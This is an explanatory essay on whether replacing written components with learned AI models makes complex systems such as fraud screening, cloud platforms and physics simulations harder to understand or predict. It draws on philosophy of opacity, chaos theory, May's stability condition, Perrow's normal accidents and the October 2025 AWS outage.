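# Does adding AI to a complex system make it harder to understand or predict?

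## What is being compared, and what do "transparent" and "predictable" mean?

A complex system has many parts, and its behaviour depends on how they interact as well as on the parts themselves. Cloud computing platforms, financial markets and card-payment networks are common examples. Such systems surprised the people who ran them long before they contained any artificial intelligence. Engineers are increasingly adding learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These often replace written components, whose behaviour people set by writing rules, equations or code. Asking whether the replacement makes a system harder to understand or predict means comparing the two versions of the system, which is easier to discuss with a specific case.

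Suppose a payment company checks every purchase against 40 rules written by its fraud investigators. One rule refuses any online purchase from an unsecured website. Another gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after the same card paid for something on a different continent. Both examples come from *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, which describes how a working fraud system operates. *RIFF* (2024), which proposes a way to generate such rules automatically, puts the usual number at tens to hundreds, so 40 is realistic. The company then replaces the rules with a model trained on its past payments. The merchants, banks, customers and thieves stay the same.

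The model might well be a neural network, which is a very long arithmetic formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Its output goes to later units, and the last one produces a single number, here an estimate of the chance of fraud. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds in an old payment, compares the output with whether the payment turned out to be fraudulent, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with millions of other payments.

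In a learned model, nobody enters a condition about continents or unsecured websites. David Weinberger's essay for Aeon illustrates the contrast with handwritten digits. A traditional programmer would specify that an 8 is a smaller circle on top of a larger one, whereas the developers of a learned model supply thousands of labelled images and specify nothing about shape. In fraud screening, the labels are partly guesswork. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a payment no one disputes within a certain time enters the training data as genuine, even if it was a theft the cardholder missed.

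These models have become large. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a family trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million people. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model with about 7 billion weights at the payment company Ant International.

A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment, usually with further training to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. For example, it might look up a customer's history, query a database, read the result and then block a card. *FAA Framework* (2025) uses a language model to do a fraud investigator's job of gathering evidence on a suspicious payment and writing the report.

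### Transparent to whom?

The most frequently cited definition of opacity, the opposite of transparency, comes from the philosophy of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that matter for knowing or justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

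This means that a process is opaque or transparent to a particular person. The 40 rules are transparent to the investigator who wrote them and opaque to a new colleague until she has read them. They are also opaque to the customer whose purchase they block, because companies keep such rules secret. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not publish any real rules, so they gave realistic examples they had made up. Replacing the rules with a model changes very little for the customer but a great deal for the investigator.

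Opacity also depends on what the person wants to find out. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that people bring different interests to the same process and often have no common standard for which elements are relevant. A customer wants to know what would have got the purchase approved. An auditor may ask whether the screening treats some nationalities worse than others, while the engineer on duty only needs to know that scores are arriving on time. In *How we built it*, Ryan Drapeau, an engineer at the payment company Stripe, describes a display that shows merchants which features of a purchase contributed to a refusal, such as the number of cards previously seen at the same internet address. This partly explains the refusal, but Drapeau grants that all such models are black boxes to some extent, deep neural networks more than most.

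Humphreys' definition is hard to use for comparisons because ignorance of one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so the old screening and the new one may both count as opaque. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition is too narrow, and proposes (in Greif's summary) that a process is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits the fraud example better, because it allows for degrees of opacity and covers the reasons for an outcome as well as the steps that led to it. The company can log every multiplication its network performs on a purchase, and an investigator reading the log may still have no idea why the purchase scored 0.97.

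### Three levels of prediction

Predictability is how well someone can forecast behaviour, and it means little unless one says whether the forecast is of a single event, a failure rate or a total. For a single event, the company may ask whether the screening will block a particular purchase and whether it will be right to do so. For the failure rate, the company may ask what share of frauds the screening will miss and what share of honest purchases it will refuse. For the total, the company may ask how much money it will lose to fraud this year.

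A rate can be well known even when single events are hard to predict. In one phase of their live test, Han and colleagues let the model score payments without acting on the scores. The 0.5% of payments with the highest scores contained 29.79% of the fraud. Stripe puts fraud at roughly one payment in a thousand. The two figures come from different companies, so combining them is only an illustration. A million payments would include 1,000 frauds. The model would flag 5,000 payments, and about 298 of those would be fraudulent. About 94% of the flagged payments would therefore be legitimate, and about 70% of the frauds would go unflagged. If thieves did not change their methods, the company could expect similar percentages the next month, but it still could not tell which of the flagged payments were fraudulent.

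Systems with equal failure rates can also differ in how well people can foresee individual failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road becomes more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger can plan around those conditions. Two others follow no simple pattern. The paper concludes that developers should prioritize making failures predictable over further gains in average performance.

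Totals depend on volume as well as on the rate. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that payment fraud in the European Economic Area held steady in 2024 at around 0.002% of the value of transactions, yet the sum lost rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion. Part of that increase could come from a rise in the rate that the rounding hides. Totals also depend on whether failures are connected. If a company averages 1,000 independent frauds a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), or 3%. That calculation does not apply if one gang finds a gap in the screening and uses it ten thousand times, because those frauds are not independent.

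### Understanding without forecasts, and forecasts without understanding

It is tempting to assume that a system people understand is one they can predict. The double pendulum, a rod swinging from the end of another rod, is the standard counterexample. Its equations of motion follow from Newton's laws and fit on a page. For large swings, however, a small error δ₀ in the measured starting position grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant that depends on the pendulum and the size of the swing. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast lasts for about

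T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because the length of the forecast depends on the logarithm of the initial error, measuring the start ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 2.3/λ, however good the measurement already was. Even with complete knowledge of the mechanism, we can forecast the pendulum's position only a short time ahead. Predictability also depends on the level of description here, since with little friction the pendulum's total energy is easy to predict for much longer.

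Learned weather models, by contrast, can forecast well, although nobody can read the reasons for a forecast from their weights. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, sees a split emerging across science between understanding and prediction, and counts neural networks among the tools that predict well but are hard to understand.

Whether AI makes a system harder to understand and whether it makes the system harder to predict are separate questions, and they can have different answers. In fraud screening, an investigator may know all 40 rules by heart and still be badly wrong about next month's losses, because thieves change their methods. After the company switches to AI, it may have a good estimate of its error rate but be unable to explain why it refused a particular purchase.

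### Harder than what?

The remaining choice is the baseline, which is what the system with the learned component is compared with. It is easy to choose the wrong baseline even with excellent data. From June to October 2026, Han and colleagues randomly divided payments among their new network and two older models. The overall loss rate was 37.88% lower with the new network than with the older of those two models, which is strong evidence that the new network is better at its job. But both older models were also learned, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a learned model replaces written rules.

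Investigators could read a written rule, and add or delete one when a new fraud scheme appeared. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, they can neither interpret nor edit the learned model; only retraining changes it, usually once, at the end of the day. But reading each rule is not enough to understand the whole set, because rules can affect one another. In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) studied systems in which the triggered rule with the highest priority decides, so switching one rule off allows another to act. Some rules also put a card or email address on a blacklist that other rules consult, and deleting the rules that fill the blacklist can stop the others from ever firing. Checking rules one at a time would therefore be a poor way to find out which ones are unnecessary. For one online merchant, an automated search found that about half of 193 rules could be removed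 while the system kept at least 95% of its recall, the share of fraud it catches.

A person can work out by hand what the rules will do with a given purchase, but has to run the network to find out what it will do. The rules' decisions are not obviously more likely to be correct, however, because the rules catch only the schemes that investigators have already discovered.

Companies also often combine rules with a model. In a pilot by the payment company Adyen, customers cut their manual rules by 86% on average, and 35% of them dropped such rules entirely, according to a promotional announcement carried by FF News (2025). At Ant International, a separate platform still combines the network's score with active rules. In practice, the comparison may therefore be between rules alone and rules that interact with a model.

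A scoring model compares more favorably with human reviewers. Reviewers can give reasons, and they can phone the cardholder to learn things that no model has in its data. But their reasons don't describe the whole process, since many brain processes are inaccessible even to the person whose brain it is (Crooked Timber, 2026). Reviewers also vary. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues observe that different experts design different rules, and Aparício and colleagues describe manual review as expensive and subject to human error. A fixed scoring model gives the same payment the same score every time, and the company can test it on a million old cases before using it. A manager may therefore find the model more predictable than the reviewers and not much more opaque. This comparison applies only to the few payments that people would have reviewed. Investigators get through a small number of alerts a day,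 while Stripe's system decides in under a tenth of a second, so people could never have reviewed every purchase.

With no screening, every decision is perfectly transparent and predictable, because the company approves everything. The losses are uncertain, however, because they depend on how many thieves notice the lack of screening. The EBA found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong customer authentication (an extra proof of identity). This is weak evidence here, because cross-border payments differ in other ways, authentication is not the same as scoring, and higher losses are not necessarily less predictable. Still, it is possible that a company with an unreadable model can forecast next year's losses better than a company with no screening.

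### Two positions

According to the continuity view, all large systems are opaque and surprising, and AI adds only more of the same. Its defenders can point out that Humphreys framed his definition for computer simulations in general, including those that run on equations and code written by people. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* finds the idea as early as 1776, in Adam Smith's remark that the number of people whose work supplies a common labourer's needs "exceeds all computation". Weinberger goes further and suggests that the real black box is the world, and that the models only reflect its tangled details.

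The other position, the difference view, is that learning adds a different kind of difficulty. Someone had a reason for each of the 193 rules, and a colleague might recover it, however badly the rules later interfered with one another, but no one ever had a reason for an individual weight. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extending Ourselves*, a summary of an earlier book by Humphreys, distinguishes computations too fast for people to follow from those with no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. The lack of an explicit algorithm seems closer to what is special about learning, since speed is a problem with any large program.

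An episode at Stripe shows how hard it is to decide between the two views using anecdotes. Engineers gave their model a new input that marked whether a business was under a distributed fraud attack. It helped less than they had hoped because, to their surprise, the model was already picking up those patterns. Maintainers of large, old programs written entirely by hand also discover behaviour that nobody on the team knew about, so the episode does not clearly support the difference view.

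A comparison at equal scale could distinguish the two views, where scale means the size of a system in parts, connections, lines of code or users. If the continuity view is right, a written component as large as the learned one, doing the same job in the same system, should be about as opaque and cause about as many surprises. If the difference view is right, the learned component should still be more opaque and cause more surprises. It could also be more opaque without causing more surprises, in which case the difference view would be right about opacity and the continuity view about prediction.

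## Why do large systems surprise the people who run them, even without AI?

According to the continuity view, AI only adds to a difficulty that every large system already has. To judge this, we need to know where the difficulty comes from in systems built from written components, and whether size is really its cause.

### More parts, many more combinations

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500, so ten times as many parts means roughly a hundred times as many pairs. If each part can be on or off, the system has 2^n possible states, a number that grows much faster than the number of pairs.

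The payment company's 40 fraud rules form 780 pairs. Each rule either fires or does not on a given purchase, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations. A program that checked a million combinations a second would take about 13 days to check them all. With 60 rules, it would take more than 36,000 years.

These figures are upper limits. Most pairs of parts in a real system never affect each other, and many combinations cannot occur. For example, no purchase is both under €10 and over €1,000. A huge number of states is also harmless if a short rule covers all of them. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, but the rules of addition predict every output. The counts explain why engineers cannot test everything, but they don't measure how often an untested combination will cause trouble.

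### How rare delays become common

A search engine may split one request among many servers and wait until all of them have answered. Suppose each server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more 1% of the time. A request that needs one server is slow one time in a hundred. If a request needs 100 servers, and their delays are independent, the chance that all of them are fast is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of requests are slow. Even if each server is slow only once in 10,000 times, a request that needs 2,000 of them is slow 18% of the time.

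Google engineers measured this effect in one of the company's services. A randomly chosen server finished within 10 milliseconds 99% of the time. For every server to finish 99% of the time, they had to allow 140 milliseconds, half of which was spent waiting for the slowest 5%.

An engineer who tests the servers one at a time will find little wrong, and so may be surprised that the whole service is slow. But anyone who knew the number of servers and their individual delays could have predicted it with a calculation. Engineers can also fix the problem without knowing why any particular server was slow. If a server hasn't answered after a short wait, the system sends the same request to another server that holds a copy of the data. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the second request after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile time from 1,800 milliseconds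 to 74, with only 2% more requests. This works only if whatever is slowing the first server isn't also slowing the second.

### When size makes prediction easier

A request that waits for its slowest server gets worse as the number of servers grows. Many of the quantities that operators care about are totals, however, and for totals size can help. Suppose n independent parts each contribute an amount with mean μ and standard deviation s (a measure of how far the amount typically lies from the mean). The total has mean nμ, but its standard deviation is only s√n, because high and low values partly cancel. The spread of the total relative to its mean is therefore

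s√n / nμ = (s/μ) × 1/√n.

If each customer's demand for computing typically varies by as much as its average, the combined demand of 100 independent customers varies by 10% of its average, that of 10,000 by 1%, and that of a million by 0.1%. A large cloud company may therefore forecast its total load more easily than a small customer can forecast its own.

The calculation fails if the parts are not independent. Imagine 10,000 machines, each out of service 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about 100 are out at any moment, and the number rarely falls below 70 or rises above 130. Now suppose the machines never fail on their own but all depend on one database, which is down 1% of the time. All the machines then work 99% of the time, and none work the other 1%. The average is 100 machines out of service in both cases. An operator who keeps 130 spares will almost always have enough in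 the first case, but can't cover an outage of all 10,000 machines in the second.

The difference between the two versions comes from coupling, which is how strongly and quickly a change in one part affects another. Scale alone cannot explain the difference, because both versions have the same number of machines.

### May's stability condition

In 1972 Robert May used a simple mathematical model of an ecosystem to work out how size and coupling together affect stability. Most ecologists then believed that complicated food webs were more stable than simple ones, because if one species disappeared, the others had more ways to adjust. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic against this belief, and his model as a counterexample.

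The model has S species, or more generally S parts, resting at an equilibrium. Left to itself, each part returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, at a rate set to 1. Any part affects any other directly with probability C, called the connectance. The strength of each effect is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, with standard deviation σ. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, restate May's result: when S is large, the system almost certainly lacks stability if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. The condition for stability is therefore

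σ√(SC) < 1.

The square root arises, roughly, because about SC other parts push on each part, and their pushes have random signs and partly cancel. Their combined size therefore grows as √(SC), just as the spread of a sum of n independent random numbers grows as √n. Once the combined push outweighs a part's own tendency to return to equilibrium, small disturbances grow. The exact argument uses eigenvalues, which give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or fade. For a large random network, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) centred on −1, and the system becomes unstable when the edge of the disc passes zero.

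With σ = 0.1 and C = 0.1, a system of 100 parts gives σ√(SC) = 0.32 and is comfortably stable. At 1,000 parts, each affected by about 100 others, the value reaches 1 and the system loses stability. Halving the connectance would raise the limit to 2,000 parts, while doubling the strength of the effects would lower it to 250. In this model, strengthening the connections reduces stability more than increasing their number by the same proportion.

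The biggest omission is structure, since neither nature nor engineers connect things at random. Allesina and Tang kept the strengths of the effects the same but changed how they were paired. In a predator-prey pair, more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the prey, so the pair counteracts disturbances. With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, a random network becomes unstable at 40 species and a network of predator-prey pairs at 304. If the two effects in each pair have the same sign, as when two species help each other or compete, the limit drops to 15. The published version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* adds that predator-prey networks of any size can be stable if the pairs are tightly coupled, so strong coupling can steady a system when it opposes disturbances.

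Dividing a network into groups can also make it more likely to be stable. May discussed small computer models of 12 species in which about 15% of the possible links between species were present. Almost none of these models were stable, but about 35% were when all the links were inside three separate groups of four species.

Real food webs do not follow the simple condition. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* examined 116 of them and found no relationship between stability and the number of species, connectance or variation in interaction strength. Other field studies have reported both positive and negative correlations between stability and the number of groups of organisms in a web, according to *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*.

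May's condition is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular cloud platform will fail. It also covers only small disturbances near an equilibrium, and an unstable system may still be predictable if it settles into a regular oscillation. But the condition disproves the idea that adding connections always makes a system safer, and it shows that parts that are stable alone can form an unstable whole.

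### Chaos and computational irreducibility

The double pendulum's fast-growing errors are an example of sensitivity to initial conditions. A simpler example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If two starting values differ by a millionth, the gap roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about 20 steps it is as large as the values themselves. The rule has only one variable, so a system doesn't have to be large to be unpredictable.

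Adding parts to a system can make its overall behaviour easier to forecast. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule beyond a few collisions, but the room's temperature and pressure are easy to forecast because they are averages over an enormous number of molecules.

Sensitivity to initial conditions is a measurement problem, because a forecaster who knew the starting point perfectly could in principle calculate the future. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, describes processes that nobody could predict with much less work than running them, even with that knowledge. He calls them computationally irreducible. A planet's orbit, by contrast, is reducible in simple cases, because a formula gives its position in a thousand years without calculating each day in between.

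Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given a suitable starting row and enough time.

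Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that people rarely need to predict every cell. They replaced each block of neighbouring cells with a single value and looked for a simpler rule that would forecast the blocks. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If one replaces each block of three cells with a 1 when all three are 1, and with a 0 otherwise, the blocks follow rule 128, under which any run of 1s shrinks from both ends until it vanishes. A forecaster can then predict, without calculating the fine detail, when a wide run of 1s will disappear.

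Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules and did not know whether more computing power would have found them for the other 16. Some of these descriptions are of little use. For Rule 110, the only rule they knew to be irreducible, the simplest forecast they found was that one five-cell pattern, if present at the start, would not come back. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that a coarser description almost always exists if the blocks are large enough.

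Still, operators may not be able to predict the events that matter to them. They may be able to forecast next month's average load, for example, but not the unlucky sequence of events that stops the service.

### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such sequences after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He calls them system accidents or normal accidents, and attributes them to two properties of the system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. Tight coupling means the effects spread quickly and there is little slack for stopping them.

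Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* uses examples to distinguish complexity from tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, everyone can see what is happening, even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also counts financial systems among those at risk, and US share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes in the 2010 Flash Crash.

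At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have easily handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made the accident worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest of the core to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

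In Perrow's account, system accidents are rare and preventable failures of single components are far more common, so he does not attribute most accidents to complexity. He does not count the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because he thinks designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

According to the theory, a tightly coupled system needs central control, because someone who can see the whole system must respond at once. If the system is also interactively complex, it needs local control too, because the people closest to a strange failure are the most likely to understand it. Perrow doubts that an organisation can have both.

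Researchers on high-reliability organisations argue that some organisations run complex systems reliably. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed that flight operations on aircraft carriers are so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, can know every task and its place in the sequence. These operations seem to have everything Perrow warns about, and by Humphreys' definition they are opaque to everyone involved, even without AI. Yet crews can run them reliably by dividing the work among specialised groups and keeping those groups in contact.

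Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) review both schools in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They say reliable organisations escape Perrow's dilemma by leaving decisions to the people on the spot while giving everyone the same training and priorities. They also describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by looking at changes over time. Crews gradually depart from written procedure to save effort, which does little harm until an emergency suddenly requires everyone to coordinate closely. A previously reliable organisation may then have the kind of accident Perrow describes.

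The evidence does not settle the dispute. Years of safe operation cannot refute a theory that predicts an accident eventually, and without a date or rate, the prediction is of limited use to an operator. Perrow complains that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking plants that had the same conditions and no accident, but his own case studies are open to the same objection.

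*Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original carrier studies looked at units such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider the conclusions of this research to be of limited use for complex, high-risk systems and argue for designing safety at the level of the whole system. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

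### Extending the theory to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy apply Perrow's theory to AI. They claim that as a system's AI components become more complex and take on a broader role, the system becomes harder to understand and normal accidents then become more frequent. They did not test this by comparing the accident rates of similar systems with and without AI. In their method, an analyst rates coupling and complexity by judgement. They try it on a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, and HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

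They do give one older example with a real comparison. In the 1970s and 1980s engineers began using adaptive controllers, which estimate a machine's properties from measurements while running it. A fixed controller, such as a thermostat, makes no such estimates. Some adaptive controllers worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then became steady again. While the machine ran steadily, the measurements contained too little information to keep the estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted until control broke down. The oscillation then supplied better information, and the estimates recovered.

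Because adaptive controllers learned from data, they could fail in a way that fixed controllers could not. But the example does not show whether adaptive control caused more failures than it prevented, and engineers later learned enough about the problem to reduce it.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A recent failure shows how much written components can surprise people on their own. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, many of its services in Northern Virginia, one of its main regions, began to fail. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours, along with Amazon's video and music streaming. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the causes in detail. Times here are in Pacific time, which AWS uses.

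The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into network addresses. AWS updates the directory automatically, using two programs. The DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic, and three copies of the DNS Enactor put the plans into effect. The copies work independently in separate groups of data centres, so the service can survive the loss of one group.

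Shortly before midnight, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but it ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor took one of the newest plans, applied it quickly, and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
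5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. DynamoDB's main directory entry was left empty, and the records were so inconsistent that no Enactor could repair them.

From 11:48 pm, programs that looked up the address could not connect. Engineers traced the fault to the directory by 12:38 am and restored it by 2:25 am. The disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, almost 12 hours after the repair. It might have ended much sooner if the parts of AWS had been loosely coupled.

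Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program keeps a temporary lease on each physical server and must use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the failure the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, which made the delays longer. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The feedback loop resembles Allesina and Tang's same-sign pairs, in which a disturbance strengthens itself. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and the leases were back by 5:28 am.

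The recovery then caused new problems. A backlog of network updates left newly started virtual computers without working connections for a while. The load-balancing service, which spreads traffic across machines, started using some of them before their connections were ready. Its health checks alternated between failing and passing, and automatic safeguards kept taking healthy machines out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched off one of those safeguards, which brought the machines back.

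Customers could not report problems during the first three hours. The support website had moved to another region, as intended, and it could bypass the account database if the database returned no response. This time the database returned wrong responses, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users.

AWS mentions no learned component in this account. Every step is an explicit procedure, such as a check, a deadline, a queue or a clean-up. AWS may use machine learning elsewhere in its platform, but none of these steps requires it.

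The outage fits Perrow's theory in some ways. The service had three Enactors to make it more reliable, and the fault arose from an interaction between two of them. One could also call it an ordinary bug, a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have prevented it. Perrow's line between a system accident and a component failure is hard to draw here because the missing check was a mistake in one component, but the long collapse that followed came from dependencies among many components.

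The people who ran the system did not predict the sequence of events in the outage, but afterwards they could understand it and reconstruct it in detail, because each program followed instructions that someone had written and others could read. AWS could identify exactly which check was out of date. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault, and began building tests for the lease recovery that had collapsed.

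## Is a learned component opaque in a way that a large program is not?

AWS engineers traced the company's outage to one outdated check, which seems to support the view that a learned component is opaque in a way that a large program is not. But they had a single failure to explain and could work backwards from it. Understanding a whole large program is much harder, and perhaps nobody can do that either.

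### A million lines of code

ATLAS is an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the machine at the physics laboratory CERN that smashes protons together. Physicists simulate these collisions to predict what the detector should record. Some of the software simulates a collision and the particles it produces, and the rest calculates how those particles would interact with the detector's materials.

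In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke use this software as their example of opacity from size. It has about a million lines of source code in several programming languages. A compiler translates the source code into instructions the machine can run, which by their rough estimate may come to 100 million lines. A person reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would finish the source code in about 17 months and the compiled code in about 139 years.

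Even someone who had read all the code would struggle to predict what the software will do. Physicists have to choose among several rival models of how quarks combine into larger particles, for example, and each model has adjustable parameters. Some parts of the detector simulation are only curves fitted to measurements. It is hard to foresee the effect of every combination of these choices. Documentation is often sloppy, and so many people contributed code that a newcomer cannot simply ask the authors.

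Boge and Grünke nevertheless think that physicists understand the software fairly well. The roughly 250,000 lines written specifically for ATLAS simulations come with about 70,000 lines of comments. Automatic tests check the parts separately and together. Most importantly, each part implements some model from physics, so physicists can work out how the parts should fit together before anyone writes the code. For instance, they knew that two stages of the simulation could generate the same outcome and count it twice, so they added a procedure that rejects the duplicates.

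This favourable verdict depends on a modest standard. Humphreys' definition requires a person to know everything relevant, but Boge and Grünke count a detail as relevant only if it helps to justify the result or gives insight into how the result arises. Most individual lines of code do neither, so a person does not need to know them.

Other programs are harder to understand. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, recalls early warnings from two computer scientists. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that programmers who keep patching a program lose track of its details and can no longer predict what it will do. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum argued that society was coming to rely on programs that no one understood any longer, so no one could know the rules behind their decisions. He added that programmers would avoid major changes to such programs, so the programs could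 only grow.

Publishing a program's code only partly remedies its opacity. Lo cites a study of OpenBSD, an operating system with public code, which found that "foundational" security flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Knowledge of how programs work can also disappear. Many businesses still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, and Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) note in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring.

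In 2010, the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg described a further problem with climate models, which Creel summarises in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. A climate model joins many smaller models, of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and its developers adjust them until they work together. They also add kludges, local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in theory. If the finished model gets rainfall right, its cloud model may be good, or an adjustment elsewhere may be cancelling out the cloud model's errors. Lenhard and Winsberg hold that people understand such a model only if they can tell how much each part contributes to its successes and failures. They think that for some climate models, no method could ever show this.

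If they are right, someone who can read each part of a written program may still be unable to judge the parts separately. Kludges also weaken the claim that someone had a reason for every written line, since the author's reason for a kludge may have been only that the model crashed without it.

### Opaque to people with full access

Much of what people call opacity has little to do with learning. In a 2016 analysis that Lo summarises, Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate concealment by companies or governments. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between how people reason and how a learned model works, which is by optimising over a very large number of quantities at once.

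An engineer who has the skills and full access faces only the mismatch. Lo points out that large hand-written systems can also exceed human-scale understanding. But he still sees a difference, because even tangled code consists of statements about objects and functions that programmers had in mind, while the numbers in a trained network often have no clear meaning even to the people who trained it.

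Mann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a longer list of eight sources of opacity. Most of these, such as complexity, missing skills, lost knowledge and secrecy, also affect ordinary software. They consider one, "foreign representation", mainly a concern for AI. A network may represent a familiar concept, such as a tree, in an unfamiliar form, spread across many units. It may also respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people, in which case the content is unfamiliar too.

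Creel asks what a skilled person with full access might still fail to know, and distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the overall rule that turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

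A person can have one kind of transparency without the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to calculate, but they found errors in the code only when they compared the results of two standard software packages. They had functional transparency without full structural transparency. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip stored bits and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal that fault, because finding it takes knowledge of the particular run.

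A deep network usually lacks functional transparency, in that an engineer can follow every multiplication without knowing what overall rule they amount to. But Creel thinks kludges (improvised fixes) can take away a climate model's functional transparency too, because they may change what its algorithm really is. So a lack of functional transparency doesn't cleanly separate learned components from written ones.

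### Opacity from training

Boge and Grünke compare the two using Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with practically unlimited powers of calculation. They call a process contingently opaque if people can't understand it but the demon could, and fundamentally opaque if even the demon couldn't. The ATLAS software and the training of a network both follow explicit algorithms, so the demon could work through every step of either, which makes both only contingently opaque.

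The ATLAS software, however, is opaque because so many models and choices interact, whereas a network is opaque partly because of how it is trained. Scientists intervene repeatedly when they tune a simulation, but a training program adjusts a network's weights without human intervention, sometimes over tens of thousands of passes through the data. The final weights contain no record of these adjustments, so an engineer cannot reconstruct them from the finished network.

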